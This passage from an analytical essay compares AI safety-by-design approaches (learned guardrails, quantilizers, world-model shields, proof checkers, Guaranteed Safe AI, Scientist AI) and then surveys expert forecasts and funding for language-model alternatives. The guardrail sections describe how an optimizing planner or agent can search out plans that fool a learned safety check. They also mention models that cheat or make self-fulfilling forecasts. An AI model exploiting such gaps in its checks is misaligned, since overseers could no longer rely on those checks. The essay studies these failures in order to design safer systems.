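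LeCun's design could make the problem worse because all its cost modules are differentiable, so a planner can calculate how a small change in its actions would change the cost. This makes planning efficient, but researchers use the same kind of calculation to construct adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that make a network give a confident wrong answer. A planner that uses it to lower a learned guardrail cost can arrive at such an input without anyone intending it.

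One remedy is to search less hard, and an inherited language model could help with this. In *Quantilizers* (2016), the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed choosing at random from the best few percent of a trusted source's suggestions instead of always taking the best one. Suppose a language model generates plans, and one in a million is harmful but passes the guardrail. Even if all of these harmful plans rank in the top tenth, choosing at random from that tenth gives a harmful plan at most once in 100,000 choices. A planner that took the best of ten million suggestions would have about ten harmful plans among its options. Choosing at random limits performance, because the system can never do much better than the language model's better suggestions. The method also assumes that the language model seldom suggests harmful plans.

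### How reliable are the world models?

A guardrail can check only what the world model predicts, and current models in LeCun's JEPA family are brittle. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, tested several planners on Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into position. LeWorldModel, a JEPA planner, succeeded 94% of the time in conditions like those of its training. In a harder robustness test, it succeeded 50.8% of the time with the normal scene and 6.0% when the background was a different colour. The success rate of PLDM, another JEPA planner, fell by the same amount. Changing the shape of the pushing object greatly reduced LeWorldModel's success rate but had no effect on PLDM's, so it is hard to predict which changes will make a given model fail.

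A third system, TD-MPC2, succeeded only 12% of the time after training on fixed recordings. Maes and colleagues suspect that its planner chose unfamiliar actions whose results its world model predicted wrongly, which would be a small example of the selection problem.

AMI Labs co-founder Pascale Fung argued in a July 2026 talk, reported in Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*, that JEPA models, the company's approach, cope much better with noise and changing surroundings than models that generate every pixel. She also pointed out that a false prediction is worse in a robot than in a chatbot, since the robot may hit something. The Push-T tests don't contradict her comparison, because they included no planner that works by generating video. They also used small models, and larger ones may do better. But even if a JEPA planner is more robust than a video generator, it isn't robust enough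 to serve as a guardrail if a new tablecloth can confuse it.

A world model can predict accurately and still be poor for planning. Maes and colleagues found that the prediction errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) reports that further training kept improving a model's predictions on the Push-T task but did not lastingly improve its plans. The model succeeded about 80% of the time where training data was sparse, about 20 percentage points less than where data was plentiful.

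Not all of these failures would be dangerous. *Stuck in Place* (2026) found that JEPA planners on pushing tasks fail mainly by stalling. The block stops moving, and the planner keeps producing the same plan. A coffee robot that stalls in the hallway is annoying but mostly harmless.

Some of the remaining failures are more worrying because the encoder had discarded information the task required. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) explains how this can happen. If actions change only a small part of the picture, an encoder can meet its training objective without representing the moving objects at all, since the rest of the scene is easy to predict. A guardrail that reads this encoder's states can't penalise harm to an object that isn't in them. An extra training signal, which trains the model to infer which action led from one state to the next, restored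 the missing objects in small models. With larger encoders, it restored the information but did not yet improve planning.

Builders might also use world models to test a robot before releasing it. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested whether seven world models could identify which changes to a scene would make a robot's policy fail. They were often wrong, especially about changes in an object's orientation, where the best model scored 59.0%. Such errors can make a policy look more robust than it is.

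LeCun's 2023 slides contain an argument against language models that also applies to world models. If each word has a probability *e* of taking an answer off course, an answer of *n* words is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. When *e* is 1%, a 100-word answer has only about a 37% chance of being correct, and so does a world model's 100-step prediction if each step has the same error rate. The formula underestimates both systems' chances because a robot can correct course by looking again after each movement, and a language model can do so by checking its work. However, looking again can't undo harm the robot has already caused, such as spilling coffee on a toddler.

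### Guardrails with measured errors

Even if a guardrail is bound to make mistakes, builders can measure them and leave a margin. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) observes that a safety score derived from a JEPA model combines two errors, one in the predicted future and one in the network that scores it. It leaves the JEPA model unchanged, trains further networks to recover the robot's movement and the location of unsafe areas, and adds a calibrated shield that can block plans.

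This kind of calibration compares predictions with what happened in a set of test cases. If 95% of the errors are smaller than 4 centimetres, the robot keeps an extra 4 centimetres away from anything it must not touch. The guarantee covers about 95% of new cases, but only if they resemble the test cases. A new background could break the guarantee. So could a planner that selects the plans with unusual errors, unless the test cases include plans chosen in the same way.

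Builders can put similar protection around a language model. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) used RL to train guardrails that correct an agent's unsafe actions instead of only blocking them. The guardrails worked with different agents in simulated driving, online shopping and assistant tasks without retraining the agents, so the inherited model can stay as it is. But the method needs a simulator that reliably shows which outcomes are unsafe, and most kinds of office work don't have one. Each guardrail also enforces one fixed definition of safety.

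### Proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean gives a much stronger guarantee. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules, whether the author is a careful mathematician or a language model that tends to cheat.

If a language model wrote a Lean proof too long for any person to read, a mathematician would still need to check only that the theorem and its definitions mean what they should and that the proof adds no hidden assumptions. A fault inherited from pretraining might slow the model's search for a proof, but it could not make Lean accept an invalid step unless the checker had a bug.

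The same method works for software, where a proof can show that a program never does certain things. Writing such proofs by hand is too much work for most software. The proof for the core of one operating system, seL4, took about 20 person-years. A language model that can write the proofs therefore makes safety by design easier.

All of this depends on a formal specification, an exact statement in the checker's language of what has to be true. A proof that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size doesn't cover larger inputs or show that the program is useful. When a language model also writes the specification, it can introduce errors there. Many of the problems AlphaProof practised on were mistranslated, and a correct proof of a mistranslated problem doesn't prove the original statement.

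Engineers could formally specify that the coffee robot's arm never moves faster than a certain speed when the sensors report something nearby. They could then prove that the control program obeys this rule whatever commands a language model sends it. They couldn't prove in the same way that the robot never frightens the toddler, because nobody has an exact definition of a frightened toddler in terms of camera pixels. The proof about speed would also be of little use if the sensors failed to detect the child.

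### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed extending this kind of guarantee to AI that acts in the world. In their framework, a world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as an upper limit on the chance of an accident.

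The words "according to the world model" matter a great deal. If the verifier proves that the chance of harm is at most *ε* when the world model is right, and *δ* is the chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters, then

probability of harm ≤ *ε* + *δ*

If *ε* is one in a million and *δ* is 5%, the proof supports a limit of only about 5%. Lowering that limit substantially requires a better world model, because a stricter proof would hardly change it. Estimating *δ* is also a matter of judgement.

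A language model could help write all three parts without anyone having to trust it. The verifier checks the proof, and people can examine the specification and the world model if both are readable. People couldn't read a JEPA model's abstract states without a great deal of interpretation. The framework is therefore better suited to explicit models made of equations and program code, which can represent a power grid well but are poor at representing a conversation.

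The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas and led by Dalrymple. Other engineers have adopted parts of the approach for narrow uses. *GURU* (2026) describes a system for spacecraft and nuclear reactors that treats a JEPA world model as "one carefully bounded component" alongside a symbolic verifier, which applies explicit rules. A separate gate lets the system refuse to act when a situation looks too different from the training data. Refusing is sensible if an operator can take over, but in some emergencies there is no time for that.

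### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio wants to change what the central model learns. He runs the research programme of LawZero, a non-profit developing what he calls Scientist AI. Scientist AI would have no goals of its own and would learn how likely a statement is to be true, whereas a language model learns what a person would probably write next. Fortune (2026) quotes Bengio as "very confident" that AI without hidden goals is possible.

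This requires a different kind of training data, which separates what someone said from what is true. If a website claims that a drug is harmless, the data would record that the website made the claim, and the model would have to infer whether the claim is true. The training must then reward honest probabilities. One standard rule gives the model a penalty of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability it assigned to what turned out to be the case. Suppose an action causes harm 20% of the time. A model that assigns harm a probability of 20% gets an average penalty of about 0.50, and one that assigns a reassuring 1% gets about 0.93. The true probability always gets the lowest average penalty.

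*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops the theory, including a mathematical limit on the risk from such a predictor. The argument depends on consequence-invariance, which roughly means that training must never favour a prediction because of what the prediction would cause. Otherwise a model might learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts. Bengio told Robert Wiblin in an April 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the guarantee covers harm an AI does "of its own accord". It doesn't cover harm from people who misuse the AI or remove its safeguards.

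LawZero's first intended product is a guardrail. An ordinary AI agent would propose an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of various harms, and the system could block the action if the risk was too high. This is a hybrid, with an untrusted language model inside a larger system that checks its actions. The selection problem remains, because the agent might still search for actions whose danger the predictor underestimates, but an honest predictor would not help the agent hide anything.

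Bengio also wants to build an agent from the predictor itself, by asking it which action is most likely to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. The system would then resemble LeCun's planner, with a single model predicting both success and harm. Choosing the action with the best prediction tends to select actions that the model overrates. Bengio says a modified form of training preserves the guarantees, but he had said little about it in public when he spoke to Wiblin.

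Scientist AI would inherit much from language models. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, it could keep almost all the techniques and data behind systems such as Claude and ChatGPT, changing mainly the training objective and the form of the data. LawZero also has a strong financial reason to start from existing weights. It has raised about $35 million, while training a model from scratch at the leading companies' scale would cost billions.

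If the hybrid does start from existing weights, the guarantee holds only if the new training also removes the old model's habits. The scoring rule penalizes a flattering or biased answer when the truth is known, but the old answer may remain when nobody can check, as with many questions about the long-term effects of an action. The reward models' preference for "freedom" is an example of such a habit. Starting from random weights would avoid this problem but not the biases in human text. Wiblin also mentions critics who doubt that the approach would be so sound in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter.

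### How much room is left

LeCun contrasts safety by design with safety by fine-tuning, which suggests that anyone who reuses a language model gives up most of the chance to design for safety. The available designs only partly support this.

| Design | What it can guarantee | What may still rest on a language model | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective-driven planner | Every plan passes through the same checks | Costs, judgements of harm, final wording | Harms that the costs or world model leave out |
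| Calibrated shield | A known error rate in familiar situations | The agent inside the shield | Unfamiliar situations |
| Proof checker | The formal statement is true | Finding the proof, often writing the statement | Anything without an exact definition |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | A limit on risk, if the world model is right | Drafts of the model, specification and proof | Surroundings that nobody can model well |
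| Scientist AI | Honest predictions, if training meets the theory's conditions | Training data, perhaps starting weights | Deliberate misuse, claims that nobody can check |

A builder has little control over what is inside a copied model. Nobody chose its weights for safety, and no current method can prove that a network with billions of weights will never deceive someone. A builder who starts from random weights has more choice about the data and the objective, but the resulting large network is just as hard to prove anything about.

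Builders have much more freedom in what surrounds the model. They can decide whether it controls a motor directly or only makes suggestions, what checks its suggestions and what happens when a check fails. Every frame in the table allows a language model inside, and LeCun's guardrails could check a plan from Claude as well as one from a JEPA planner. The frames protect best where people can say exactly what they want, as in mathematics, much of software and some of engineering.

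Outside those areas, leaving out the language model still leaves harm undefined. A planner that manages a hospital has to learn to recognise neglect, unfair treatment and false reassurance. Human writing is the richest source available for learning these ideas, so a builder who wants guardrails against such harms will probably use a language model to write or judge them, even if the planner itself doesn't contain one.

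## Surveys, stated expectations and investment

Most researchers building alternatives to language models think scaling up today's models will not be enough. Far fewer say that the eventual system will contain no language model, and the replacement view depends on that stronger claim.

### Hassabis and LeCun

Demis Hassabis is the most prominent supporter of the hybrid view. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (2026), that he was sure large foundation models would be "the key component of the final AGI systems". He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system with every cognitive ability that people have. He questioned only whether foundation models are "a key component or the only component". He thinks one or two big ideas may be missing, in areas such as continual learning, memory and long-term planning,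 and he expected AGI in five to ten years. He hopes to blend foundation models with the learning methods of AlphaZero.

"Foundation model" is a broader term than "language model". Gemini takes in images and video as well as text, and Hassabis plans to eventually merge Google's video generator into the same model. His prediction could therefore come true even if text became a small part of such a model's training data.

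LeCun made his best-known forecast at Davos a year earlier. According to the transcript of the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*, he gave language models a shelf life of three to five years and said that by then "nobody in their right mind would use them anymore". He immediately limited this claim to their use as the central component of an AI system. Later in the session he said, without this qualification, that they are "not going to be with us five years from now", which would be January 2030.

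The narrower version leaves room for a language model that turns thoughts into words. LeCun compared language models to Broca's area, a small region of the brain that handles language, and said that thinking happens in the frontal cortex, which nobody knows how to reproduce. He told Gamble in *AI for the Real World* that "language will serve as an interface to a system that thinks". This fits the dialogue design in his slides, where a language model puts the planner's answer into words. A builder could train such an interface from random weights, but LeCun's former group at Meta started VL-JEPA partly from existing language models.

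The broader version is hard to reconcile with his other remarks. He told Gamble that language models work well for coding and mathematics because reasoning in those fields is mostly symbol manipulation. People would presumably keep using them for both until something else did better. In April 2026, according to Brown University, he said that within five years researchers might at best be convinced they are "on a good path" to human-level AI. So a replacement would have to displace language models by 2030 while still falling short of human intelligence.

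Becher (2026), in *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong*, reports that LeCun's company, AMI Labs, does not aim to compete with the makers of ChatGPT and Claude and will start with healthcare, robotics, wearable devices and industrial automation. LeCun also supports Project Tapestry, in which countries and institutions would train a shared foundation model without pooling their data. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* describes the project as his answer to the decline of Llama, Meta's open language model. He seems to expect models of this kind to be useful for some years yet.

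In practice, Hassabis and LeCun disagree mainly about whether the language model will do the thinking. This matters for safety because a language model that only puts the answers into words can introduce a false detail but has little influence over what the system does.

### Sutskever, Marcus and Sutton

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which plans for now to do research without selling products. In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was now returning to research "just with big computers". He doubted that 100 times more scale would transform everything.

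His main complaint is that language models generalise much worse than people. He imagines one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and another who does very well after 100. The second will probably have the better career, and he thinks today's models resemble the first. Evolution might explain why people learn to see and walk so easily, but it can't have prepared them for mathematics or programming. He concludes that people have a better learning method. He has ideas about what it is but won't discuss them publicly.

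Many people took the interview to mean that scaling was over. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports that Sutskever soon corrected this. He said that the current approach would keep producing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing. This leaves open whether he would keep a language model. A better learning method could train a new network from scratch or improve a language model's pretraining, and he mentioned a "souped-up" form of pretraining as one possible next step.

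Gary Marcus is more explicit about wanting a hybrid. He has argued since the 1990s that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules, an approach now called neurosymbolic AI. In one of his early experiments, a small network learned to copy binary numbers but was trained only on even ones, which end in 0. When given an odd number, it failed to copy the final 1. The rule "output equals input" would copy it correctly, because the rule applies to any number. Today's language models are vastly larger and trained on far more varied data, so the experiment doesn't show that they would make the same mistake. Marcus's approach still needs a neural network for tasks that rules handle badly, and a language model is an obvious candidate. Yuan Cao's start-up, Unreasonable Labs, combines language models with symbols and rules in this way.

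Sutton told Sequoia Capital that fluent language is perhaps 20 or 25 percent of intelligence, and that language models "might be at risk" once machines can learn continually. Oak Lab, the start-up he founded with Khurram Javed, rules out using copied weights but does not rule out pretraining.

### What the surveys asked

The best-known survey comes from a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which published its report in March 2025. The panel asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI. There were 475 respondents, most of them academics, and 76% thought this "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

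This is good evidence that many researchers doubted scaling, though the respondents were not a random sample of the field. It is also getting old, because "current approaches" now covers much more than it did then. Reasoning models were only a few months old when the report came out, and someone who answered "unlikely" may have been thinking of larger chatbots rather than language models trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning.

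The survey had no question about whether AGI would contain a language model, and nobody seems to have published a survey or forecasting question on this. The 76% could all expect hybrids or all expect a complete replacement. A researcher can be confident that scaling will fail and still expect AGI to contain a language model. Suppose they are 80% sure that scaling will fail, and think that if it does, there is a 75% chance that builders will add the missing piece to a language model. If scaling succeeds, AGI will contain a language model anyway, so the total chance that it contains one is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75, or 80%.

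A useful question would have to specify what is reused, because Javed could truthfully answer "no" if asked about copied weights and "yes" if asked about human text.

Even a well-worded survey would deserve only moderate weight, because experts have a poor record of predicting which methods will succeed. Sutton calls neural networks' skill with language "totally unanticipated". LeCun says researchers have underestimated the difficulty of human-level AI for 70 years. In January 2025 he said language models were incapable of reasoning, but by 2026 he was making an exception for mathematics and coding.

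### The money

Transformer gives most of the funding figures below, and Patel's interview gives SSI's.

| Company | Money raised | Place for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Over $1 billion | Not ruled out; LeCun expects language to be an interface |
| World Labs | $1 billion in 2026 | Not ruled out; its first product accepts text |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Over $1 billion | Plans to learn without imitating human data |
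| Safe Superintelligence | $3 billion | Undisclosed |
| Oak Lab | No public figure | No copied weights; pretraining allowed |
| Unreasonable Labs | $13.5 million | Keeps one |

The first product from World Labs, computer-vision pioneer Fei-Fei Li's company, turns text, pictures or video into three-dimensional scenes. Only Ineffable Intelligence comes close to ruling out language-model parts, and even its founder, David Silver, does not predict that language models will disappear. When he announced the company, he wrote that other forms of AI, including generative language and code, "will succeed in my absence".

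These companies have raised about $6 billion between them. According to the newsletter *OpenAI Closes $122B Round at $852B Valuation*, OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round, which is about 20 times as much.

The ratio exaggerates the difference in research budgets because, as Sutskever pointed out, companies with products spend much of their money on running models for customers and on engineers and sales staff. Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI was already spending $5 to $6 billion a year on experiments, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever thinks SSI has enough to prove an idea, because early tests can be small. The first transformer experiments used at most 64 chips, which he says equal about two of today's.

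An investment also doesn't show that the investor expects the company to succeed. World Labs reportedly raised money at a valuation of $5 billion. That price would be about right if the company had a 0.6% chance of becoming worth as much as OpenAI and were otherwise worthless, ignoring the wait and the dilution from later rounds. Fashion also influences investment. Alexandre LeBrun, the chief executive of AMI Labs, predicted in March 2026 that within six months every company would call itself a world model to raise funding.

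The companies that make language models also fund the search for alternatives. Hassabis says Google can pursue both larger models and new architectures "with maximum force". OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures. If either company finds a new architecture, it will already have language models to combine it with.

Nearly all these people would profit if others believed them. Hassabis sells access to a foundation model, while LeCun, Silver, Sutskever and Sutton have companies built on the idea that language models lack something. Some of their interviewers are also interested parties. Gamble's firm, Zetta, has invested in AMI Labs, and Sutton said during the Sequoia interview that he had talked to his hosts that day about investing.

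Opinions that go against a speaker's interests deserve more weight. LeCun made his five-year forecast while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which was spending heavily on language models, so he can't have adopted the view to promote AMI Labs. At Davos in 2026, Hassabis said that today's systems are "nowhere near" AGI, while executives at OpenAI and Anthropic were saying that theirs would soon rival human intelligence (Fortune, 2026). His remark seems candid about his own product, but it also suits Google, because he regards its large research staff as an advantage over its rivals, and that advantage is bigger if breakthroughs are still needed.

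### How soon anyone would need a replacement

If Scott Alexander is right that companies will stay with language models for as long as the models keep improving, the date of any replacement depends on how long the improvement continues. In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, measured on code from its own software. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better.

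overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's log-perplexity figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between 2.7 equally likely tokens, and that of the model at 0.76 to a choice between 2.1.

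Most of the recent progress came suddenly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year from February, seven times as fast. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate and almost three years at the old one.

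Raschka (2026) takes the record as support for the view in his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. This is a fair reading, and it counts against the idea that language models have already run out of useful data. It is less clear how long the new pace will last. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum comment, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, which would make the jump mostly catching up. The drop from 0.99 to 0.76 took about four years, and at that average rate the next 0.06 would take about one more year.

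Lower loss also doesn't translate directly into ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a falling loss curve for Anthropic's models too, but noted that loss doesn't measure whatever RL adds. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR found no break in two broad capability indices to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's researchers hypothesize that this mismatch may arise because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

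Language models could keep improving even if pretraining stalled. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open reasoning models whose base models had the same loss. Later models scored higher, and their scores rose about half as fast as those of the best open models (plausible range 35 to 75 percent). He is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' private models. If it does, a halt in pretraining would slow their progress without creating an immediate need for a new kind of model.

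None of this refutes LeCun, because the record measures only the prediction of code, one of the two fields in which he already thinks language models work. It doesn't cover robots or factories. But it does make it harder for a rival to sell a general assistant. Javed expects new methods to perform worse before they perform better, and expects companies with products to avoid them for that reason. If a start-up took three years to match the language models of 2026, customers would by then be using newer ones. It could rely on investors' money until it caught up, choose a market where language models are weak, as AMI Labs has done, or build on a language model.

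Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the whole industry already does the last of these. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he writes that the techniques of modern AI are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a huge amount of data. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but it accurately describes AlphaEvolve and SIMA 2.

Fast progress could also bring a replacement sooner, if language models become good enough at research to design one. OpenAI says in its post that a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as early as 2027.
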